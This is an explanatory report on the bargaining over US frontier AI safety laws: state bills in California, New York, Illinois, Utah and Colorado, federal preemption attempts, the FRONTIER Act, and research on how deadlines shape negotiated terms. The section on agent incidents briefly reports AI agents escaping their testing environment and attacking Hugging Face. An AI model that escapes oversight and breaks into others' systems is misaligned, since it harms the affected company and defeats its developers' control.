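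OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, but that does not show that both wanted audits. OpenAI's testimony emphasised a national standard, and it may have accepted the audit clause to get a third state to adopt such a standard. Anthropic was more positive. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, praised the bill's "enforceable accountability" after the House vote. The clause was also easier to accept than New York's original version, since the auditor would not judge whether safeguards were adequate and the state would not automatically see the full findings.

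The models had also changed. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, and Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public. Illinois legislators who heard this in May 2026 had more reason to want outside checks than legislators in California and New York had a year earlier.

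Pritzker's support may also have helped keep audits in the Illinois bill, which he publicly welcomed on the day it passed. In California, SB 53 lost its audit requirement while Newsom's office was negotiating over the bill, though that does not prove that his staff asked for the deletion.

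## How does the prospect of federal preemption affect the bargaining?

Congress has not preempted the states' frontier AI laws, but the possibility that it will has affected negotiations since 2025. A company that expects Congress to override the states soon has little reason to make concessions to a state legislator. If it expects Congress to do nothing, it may do better to help write a mild state law and persuade other states to copy it. State laws have also changed what Congress can pass. The senators who tried to block state AI laws in 2025 offered no federal safety rules in return. A year later, the main House bill included duties stricter in several respects than any state's, and its sponsors still had to narrow its preemption clause.

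### Federal attempts to block state laws

In June 2025 the Senate was considering a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, negotiated a milder version. It would have lasted five years and spared state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. The moratorium was still tied to federal broadband funding, so a state that enforced a law on catastrophic risk might have lost money. Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after agreeing to it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

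Eight days after the Senate vote, Senator Wiener announced the amendments that made SB 53 a transparency bill. He had been waiting for the governor's working group, which reported in June, so the vote may not explain his timing. But the vote did mean that SB 53's opponents could no longer count on Congress to make the bill pointless.

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the yearly defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes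 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed another route, a policy statement under which a state law could be preempted if it conflicted with "a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Apparently, neither approach had produced a court ruling by late November.

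A lawsuit can influence legislators before a judge rules on it. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a broader law that did not focus on frontier models. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC said removed many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original law once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change they would have made anyway.

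States with frontier laws were harder to deter. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 the following July. Both lead large Democratic states and had little to fear politically from a dispute with the administration, unlike Republican legislators in Utah.

### The Republican bill that the White House opposed

Utah's HB 286 resembled California's law, with the same compute threshold, nearly the same revenue test and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, added two stronger provisions. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue, and it would have required large developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

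A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent in January 2026. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) takes these quotations from the technology news site The Next Web.

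Most opponents are willing to bargain. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, offered to drop its opposition to SB 53 in return for amendments. The White House, however, called HB 286 unfixable, signaling to Fiefia that no amendment would help. He could not trade away the child protection plan or the right to sue, because nobody was offering anything in return.

It is less clear how much the letter contributed to the bill's failure. The House had postponed its vote on 5 February, a week before the letter, though the White House may have shared its views earlier. Accounts of how the bill failed also conflict. Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the Senate, but legislative records show that it never passed the House. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia withdrew it, which fits the records better. House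 members had little reason to take a difficult vote on the bill if they expected the Senate's leader to stop it.

The quoted passages don't explain why the White House objected so strongly to a bill much like existing laws in California and New York. It may have objected because a Republican state's support would have made it harder to dismiss frontier AI laws as a Democratic project.

On 23 June, the day Alex Bores lost his primary in Manhattan, Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had many reasons for choosing Fiefia, so the result does not prove that they wanted HB 286. A week before the vote, he and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, had signed a letter opposing a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws.

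He plans to bring the bill back next session. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, he said Utah lawmakers were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. He also suggested the states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Under that division, Utah could keep HB 286's child protection plan, but Congress would have authority over most of the bill's other duties.

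### Deemed compliance and "reverse federalism"

A state can voluntarily defer to federal rules. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they met certain federal or international ones. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call deemed compliance, the state law stays in force. It would have given OpenAI much of what preemption offers without a vote in Congress.

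SB 53 contains a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, even if that standard doesn't require it to send reports to California. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law. The clause does not recognise international rules, and it covers only incident reports, so a developer that uses it must still publish a safety framework.

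OpenAI later adopted a strategy it called "reverse federalism", in which states pass nearly identical laws and Congress eventually adopts their common text as the national standard. This explains why OpenAI, which had wanted to avoid state rules, lobbied New York to copy California's law and then supported Illinois's bill. If later states use the same text, a developer can comply with all of their laws through one framework and one set of procedures. The developer can also influence a future federal law by taking part in the state negotiations.

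The strategy has a drawback for the developer because any state can add to the common text, as Illinois did with its yearly audits. A company that operates nationally cannot easily avoid a duty that only one large state imposes, and Congress may treat the strictest state's version as its starting point.

Anthropic seems to want each new state law to add duties that the previous one left out. It endorsed SB 53, which didn't require audits, then an Illinois bill that did, and by July 2026 it wanted governments eventually to be able to block dangerous releases. Its difference from OpenAI is partly one of emphasis, since both companies supported the Illinois bill and Anthropic has also said it would prefer federal rules. The difference matters more for the next state, because OpenAI's strategy gives a sponsor a reason to copy the existing text unchanged, while Anthropic's record suggests that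 it would support a stricter bill.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and asked for comments before introducing it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the draft's frontier provisions appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft uses the states' $500 million revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

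The draft offered supporters of regulation more than most states had given them. Large developers would have had to hire federally licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Employees would also have had whistleblower protection. But the deadline for reporting incidents, 15 days according to Tech Times, was weaker than the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois would have lost.

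In exchange, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), said the draft would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

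The exchange was uneven because the preemption clause covered the development of any AI model, while the new safety duties applied only to the largest frontier developers. California would have lost a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, even though the draft's safety duties addressed a different problem. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock argued for fixing the draft instead of abandoning it.

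Other critics rejected the exchange itself. The 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", presumably by arguing that a law on chatbots or discrimination actually regulated AI development. Fiefia, who signed their letter, told the December panel that three years of preemption could prevent states from responding to new risks. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith reported. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

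Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. But the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Stronger duties might help Obernolte and Trahan win over Democrats who disliked preemption, but would make it harder to get the president's signature.

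### What the FRONTIER Act changed

The drafters spent seven weeks revising the draft. They also split it, because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan and four other members on 23 July.

The new bill's preemption clause, Section 9(b), would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause. States could keep general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors, and conditions on their own purchases.

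The bill's own duties are stricter than the state laws in several ways:

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Reportable even if nobody is hurt |
| Yearly audit of compliance | No | Yes | Yes |
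| Outside review of whether safeguards are adequate | No | No | At least every six months, for the largest developers |
| Government access to what companies redact from published documents | No general right | No general right | Developers must send unredacted copies |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for each day of a violation |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | No | No | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |
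| Whistleblower clauses | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these terms had failed in the states, including the duty to report the theft of a model even if no one has been hurt yet. Under the text that LegiScan links to, a developer would have to report a theft to the federal government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred.

The yearly compliance audit requirement closely follows Illinois's. It has the same rules on auditors' competence and financial interests, the same permission to forbid note-taking, and the same odd provision that gives officials access to a report only in redacted form. A separate clause largely fixes this by requiring the developer to send the full version of any document it redacts to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, though not to the attorney general.

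The larger federal addition is a second kind of outside check, by a licensed "independent verification organization" that would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. Illinois's auditor can only check whether the company kept its promises. If the invented laboratory Alder set its limit at useful answers to 190 out of 200 questions about making pathogens, the Illinois auditor could find full compliance, while the federal verifier would have to decide whether the limit itself was reckless.

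Weighing benefits against a small chance of mass death is a matter of judgement, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Verifiers would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe followed, which should make them more willing to take on the work but removes one reason to be careful. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

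If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable after a new finding. In return, developers could challenge an order in court, and no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

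The bill also changes who bears the heavier duties. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A startup funded mainly by investors could therefore have to publish a safety framework, even if it would be exempt under the states' $500 million revenue test. A regional bank that trained one frontier model for its own use would have only the basic duties. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

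The July changes won over some critics. Bullock, who had called the June draft net-negative, described the FRONTIER Act as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, called it meaningfully better than the draft. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, in which Rep. Lori Trahan's office collected praise for the bill. It leaves out outright opponents, although several of the people it quotes also wanted further changes.

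The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted states to keep their laws until federal replacements were ready. The bill would give companies a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If preemption took effect at once, a developer might spend most of that year with no enforceable framework. A court could also read the word "new" in Section 9(b) as sparing state laws already in force, although Trahan's office says the clause is meant to preempt them.

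Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's and Illinois's whistleblower clauses would probably survive, because Section 9(b) doesn't list whistleblower protections, but they might become much less useful. California protects an employee who reports that her company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. If federal law displaced those rules, there would be no such violations to report.

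### The agent incidents

The politics had begun to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at cyberattacks. Bullock writes that the White House had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's security risks and had responded mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Around the beginning of June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. The reviews were much weaker than the duties in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, but the administration could no longer easily argue that the government had no reason to look at models before their release.

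The sponsors gained a more vivid argument in July, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Statements by Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, show the change in emphasis. When she backed the June draft, she warned against "falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Seven weeks later, she called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

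Revisions to the bill were nearly finished when the incident happened, so it cannot explain most of the text. But it did make the states' narrower reporting rules look weak. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody, the loss of control alone would be reportable under the FRONTIER Act but not in California, New York or Illinois.

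By September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates, but preemption remained harder to agree on.

### The midterms and floor preemption

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports one exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters who worry about data centres may care mostly about electricity bills,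 so the figure is weak evidence of support for safety frameworks.

Sixteen days after the election, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that changed Section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of November. Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

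The timing suggests that the election gave her more freedom. In July she needed Republicans because they controlled the House, and their main reason to accept new duties was a uniform national rule. From January a Democratic majority could pass the bill in the House without them. But 56 senators are short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and neither house has the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. She may therefore still need Republicans to support a bill that she has made less attractive to them.

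Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective, and the answer can depend on how much of each law is compared. California's 15-day reporting deadline is clearly weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline. The comparison is harder for Illinois's audit, which covers transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements as well as the safety framework, while the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit covers only the framework. A court that compared only the audit clauses might keep Illinois's, but a court that compared all the outside checks in each law might find Illinois's system weaker because of the federal verifiers.

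Industry has less to gain from this version. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had argued that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and concerns AI laws in general. States enacted 131 such laws in 2025, very few of which regulate frontier models. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, told the December panel that companies wanted one harmonised standard, not preemption "for its own sake." A federal floor would set a minimum standard but would let states such as Illinois add to it.

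EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed a different compromise at the same event. Congress would set national protections as strong as the strongest in any state and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to pass their own laws, though Congress would have to keep up with the states.

Also in November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of a separate House bill. Beyer also helps lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, introducing a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Their bill could make the FRONTIER Act look moderate to companies that once opposed any federal duties.

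The elections strengthened the states as well. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, so advocates who dislike a federal compromise have more states where they could pass a stronger law. That gives companies more reason to want a national rule, but they now have less chance of getting one that overrides state laws completely.

If both houses don't pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year. Scott Wiener, one of the new members who will vote on any such law, has published an agenda for Congress that includes independently verified safety standards. These are a stronger form of the outside checks that he accepted and then lost in SB 53.

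## Do deadlines weaken the final terms?

Lawmakers loosened most of these bills late in bargaining, but the deadline was probably not the main reason. In New York, Illinois and Colorado, some terms became stricter in the final two weeks. The terms weakened most when a governor was unwilling to sign the existing text, or in private talks that ended well before the deadline.

### Why the last offer matters

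*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models public votes on local spending. An official proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a default level.

Suppose most voters want to spend $4 million on schools and prefer whichever option is closer to that figure. If rejecting the proposed budget would leave the schools with nothing, voters will accept almost $8 million. If rejecting it would leave the schools with $3 million, voters will accept only up to $5 million. An official who wants a large budget therefore does best when rejection would leave the schools with little or nothing.

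The political scientist Charles Cameron applied similar reasoning to American presidents in *Veto Bargaining* (2000). Congress makes an offer, and the president can refuse it. If Congress knew exactly what the president would accept, it would have little reason to send him a bill he would veto. But it has to guess, and a president can use a veto to get a better bill later. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 fits this account, since Wiener returned the next year with a milder bill, which Newsom signed.

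The order is different in New York, where the legislature passes a bill first but the governor can then propose a replacement as a condition of signing, so she makes an offer too. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. On a scale of strictness, no law scores 0, the governor's ideal law scores 4 and the legislature's ideal scores 8. Each side prefers whichever outcome is closer to its own ideal.

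| Who makes the last offer | What New Yorkers have without a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 0 | Just under 8 |
| Governor | 0 | 4 |
| Governor | 4, because of California's law | 4, or slightly more if a veto would hurt her |

The deadline and each side's preferences are the same in both rows. In the first, the governor signs a law of 7.9 because it is slightly closer to her ideal than no law. In the second, she offers 4, and the legislature accepts because the alternative is no law.

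The third row is closer to what happened in December 2025. California's law already bound the largest developers, so the legislature would have lost almost nothing by rejecting a copy of it.

That alone would not make the governor concede anything, because she also gets her ideal 4 if the bill dies. She needs a reason to avoid a veto. If vetoing a popular AI bill would hurt her as much as moving one point from her ideal, she will accept a result as high as 5. The sponsors refused Hochul's copy and won some concessions, but not the ban on dangerous releases, which is roughly what a result between 4 and 5 would look like.

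The default matters less if one side can keep making offers. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who makes several offers in turn, with voters choosing each time between the new offer and the terms already in place. When there are enough different terms to trade, the proposer ends up with her favourite outcome whatever the default was. A short deadline might therefore protect the other side, because a governor who starts negotiating with ten days left has time for only a few offers.

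### What deadlines do in experiments

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker studied last-minute agreements in laboratory experiments published in 1988. Pairs of people had a fixed number of minutes to divide lottery tickets, and each person's share of the tickets was their chance of winning a prize. Pairs that failed to agree in time got nothing. Many agreements came in the last few seconds, and this pattern varied much less across versions of the experiment than the terms of the agreements did.

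A later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey varied the deadline. Students took a general knowledge quiz and then negotiated in pairs over how to split an imaginary salary budget. The experimenters told them that in the past the better performer had received two-thirds, which gave the student with the higher score an argument for more than half. Some pairs had ten minutes to agree and others had 90 seconds.

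| | Ten minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Agreements reached in the last five seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Average share of the better performer, when they agreed | 59% | 60% |

The short deadline made failure about seven times as common but hardly changed the average split. Pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals on average, so a lack of time to type doesn't fully explain the failures. The deadline seemed to increase failures more when the first proposals were far apart, though the evidence for that was weaker.

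If legislators behave like these students, a tight deadline should kill bills more often than it weakens them. But the comparison is loose, because the students were dividing one sum of money between two people. A bill has dozens of terms, many people can stop it, and some of them may want it to fail.

A deadline can also affect what negotiators do long before it arrives. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) describes two problems it can cause: "stalling", in which negotiators stop making concessions until near the deadline, and "deadlock", in which they stop for good. Extending the deadline hurts negotiators who are stalling and helps those who are deadlocked. This distinction is useful for Colorado, where legislators kept extending their deadline.

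### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of days between the amendment that settled most of the terms and the next important date. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each have two rows because some changes strengthened their terms and others weakened them.

| Bargaining round | Decisive text | Days left | Who could block it | Change in terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 15 August 2024 | 16, to the end of the session | Appropriations committee, either house, governor | Looser |
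| SB 53, committee stage | 16 July 2025 | 58, to the end of the session | The same | Stricter |
| SB 53, final text | 5 September 2025 | 7, to the end of the session | Either house, governor | Mostly looser |
| RAISE Act, governor's redline | 9 December 2025 | 11, to the governor's deadline | Governor, legislative leaders | Much looser than the June bill |
| RAISE Act, compromise | 19 December 2025 | 1 at most | The same | Stricter than the redline |
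| Illinois SB 315 | 19 May 2026 | 12, to the end of the session | Either house, governor | Mixed, with audits kept |
| Colorado SB 189 | 1 May 2026 | 12, to the end of the session | Either house, governor | Much looser than the 2024 law |
| EU code of practice | 10 July 2025 | 23, to the start of legal duties | European Commission; companies could refuse to sign | Mixed, with outside evaluation kept |

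SB 53 is the best evidence that deadlines weaken the final terms. Legislators tightened the bill in July and mostly loosened it in September, with the same author, governor and session throughout. But the negotiators also changed. Members of a policy committee added the July terms at a public hearing, while Wiener settled the September terms in talks that included the governor's office.

Illinois is the best counterexample. The House voted on SB 315 only two weeks after the bill was announced, less time than California's legislators spent on SB 53 after July. Illinois legislators still kept the audits, though they delayed them by a year.

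The number of days left does not predict the outcome well. Illinois and Colorado had the same number of days left but very different results. In New York, the sponsors won all their concessions in the last eleven days, after the governor had removed nearly everything in one draft.

### Colorado's moving deadline

Colorado's SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It isn't a frontier AI law, but it is a useful comparison because the same legislators negotiated over it as one deadline after another approached. According to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise the law almost as soon as Polis had signed it. It was originally due to take effect on 1 February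 2026.

The first attempt began on 28 April 2025, in the last days of that year's session. Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone proposed SB 318, which among other changes would have removed the duty to use "reasonable care" against discrimination, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). A Senate committee voted 5–2 on 5 May to stop the bill, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows.

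KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reports that Polis and other leading Democrats then asked for a delay until January 2027 with "just hours remaining" in the session. The next night, supporters tried to add the delay to an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office. Colorado Politics (2025) reported that at about 10:20 p.m. the House majority leader got permission to limit debate to an hour. Titone opposed the delay and talked until the bill died, according to Government Technology.

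In this case, the deadline preserved the stricter terms. SB 205 was already law and would stay in place if legislators did nothing, and with so little time left, one determined legislator could block any change. The usual claim that late bargaining weakens the terms assumes that there will be no law if negotiators fail to agree.

Polis put the subject on the agenda of an August special session, called mainly to fill a $750 million budget gap. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that a deal seemed close by the night of Sunday 24 August but had collapsed by the next morning. Rodriguez dropped his thirteen-page rewrite and replaced each mention of 1 February 2026 with 30 June 2026, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The House passed the delay 48–14 and the Senate 29–3. All but two of the "no" votes came from Democrats, some of whom thought the legislature was letting technology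 lobbyists bully it.

Rodriguez told Denver7 that large technology companies disliked the deal's liability terms. On the Senate floor he said the industry would "rather return to" the 2024 law than accept the compromise, according to the Kiowa County Press. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short". It seems odd for companies to prefer a law they had spent more than a year attacking, unless they expected legislators to weaken it or postpone it again before it took effect. No company publicly said it expected this.

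### How Colorado replaced its law

Polis then set up a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended. Its meetings were not fully public. The group released a draft in March 2026, and Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 189, on 1 May, according to Westword (2026). It passed on 12 May, a day before the session ended, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate. Polis signed it two days later.

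SB 189 starts on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 law never took effect. Suppose a woman applies for a flat, and a large landlord rejects her after its software gives her a low score. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the landlord has to tell her within 30 days what part the software played. She can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person reconsider the decision, but the landlord has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

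The 2024 law would also have required the landlord and the software's developer to take reasonable steps against discrimination before she applied, and to assess the risks regularly. SB 189 drops those duties, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that it also drops bias audits. The applicant can still sue under older discrimination laws. Vivek (2026) explains in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that SB 189 explicitly divides liability between developers and the businesses that use their systems according to fault.

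Rodriguez complained to a committee that his own bill had "no testing, no requirements", a slight exaggeration, since it includes a right to human review. But little of the weakening happened in May. The working group had published most of the terms about two months before the session ended, and Rodriguez called the final bill "98%" the group's work, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026).

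The most significant late change made the bill stricter. The working group's draft had given companies up to 90 days to correct a violation before the attorney general could act. SB 189 allows 60 days, and none for knowing or repeated violations. The guaranteed period ends in 2030. Adam Burrows, a venture capitalist in the group, objected that a start-up founded later would need the same chance to correct its mistakes.

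The default had also changed since the previous year. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the attorney general agreed in April to suspend enforcement of the 2024 law, so consumer groups could no longer assume that a failed negotiation would leave them with a working law. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the value of the groups' default had fallen towards zero, which gave them reason to accept much less. Rodriguez gave another reason, the amount technology companies had spent on the issue, and both may be true.

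Whether the August delay was a mistake depends on why the two sides hadn't agreed. If they were deadlocked, it gave them time to reach the agreement they found nine months later, but it rewarded the companies for waiting if they were stalling. A nearly finished deal collapsed overnight, which looks more like deadlock, but the companies' position improved so much during the delay that waiting would have been a sensible strategy. The new date might slip, because xAI's lawsuit could delay SB 189 too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

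### The European code that came out late

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI in fairly broad terms. A voluntary code of practice gives the detail, and a company that signs and follows it can more easily show that it complies with the Act. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the independent experts who wrote it missed that date. The European Commission published the final version on 10 July, and the legal duties began on 2 August.

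Outside evaluation was one of the disputed subjects, as it was in the American states. The first draft, in November 2024, called in general terms for independent experts to assess the riskiest models. The third, in March 2025, would have had developers obtain an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, unless the model was sufficiently safe.

The final code kept outside evaluation before release. Developers can skip it if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators' task also seems narrower, because the final text focuses on testing the model, while the March draft covered the wider assessment of its risks. Even so, the code calls for an outside check of the model itself, which none of the three American state laws requires.

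Lobbying was heavy throughout. Google and Meta publicly criticised the drafts, and companies argued that the code demanded more than the Act did. The US government also objected to the code. In early July, dozens of European companies asked the Commission to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large developers had better access to the drafters than civil society groups did.

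Missing the May date gave lobbyists about ten more weeks, but it did the drafters little harm because no company had duties to meet yet. The August date mattered more because, without a code by then, developers would have had to work out for themselves how to comply with the Act. This may have helped keep the evaluation clause in the code, since a company that wanted guidance by August had some reason to accept a code it disliked. Companies could also refuse to sign, as Meta did, so they had less need to remove every clause they opposed.

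### Vetoes, closed rooms and haste

The governor's position predicts the outcome better than the number of days left. Hochul wanted California's law for New York, Polis had spent two years asking legislators to change SB 205, and Newsom's office took part in the final talks on SB 53. All three governors got looser texts. Pritzker, by contrast, publicly welcomed Illinois's bill, and no report shows him asking legislators to remove the audits.

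SB 1047 is a less clear example, because the August 2024 amendments responded mainly to companies' concerns and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Legislators may have tried to guess what he would accept and been wrong, which Cameron's account allows for.

Deadlines make a veto more threatening. If a California governor vetoes a bill in May, its author has months left to pass another version. After the session ends in September, the author normally has to wait until the next year. Newsom could therefore ask for more in the last week of the session than in spring. In New York, the governor also influences when her own deadline starts, which let Hochul wait six months and then negotiate in under two weeks.

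Private bargaining is a separate problem that can occur without a deadline. Colorado's working group wrote its draft largely behind closed doors months before the session ended, while California's suspense file combines private bargaining with a deadline. Illinois legislators also did much of their bargaining in private, but they kept the audits. Secrecy may help the side with the best access, which isn't always the same side.

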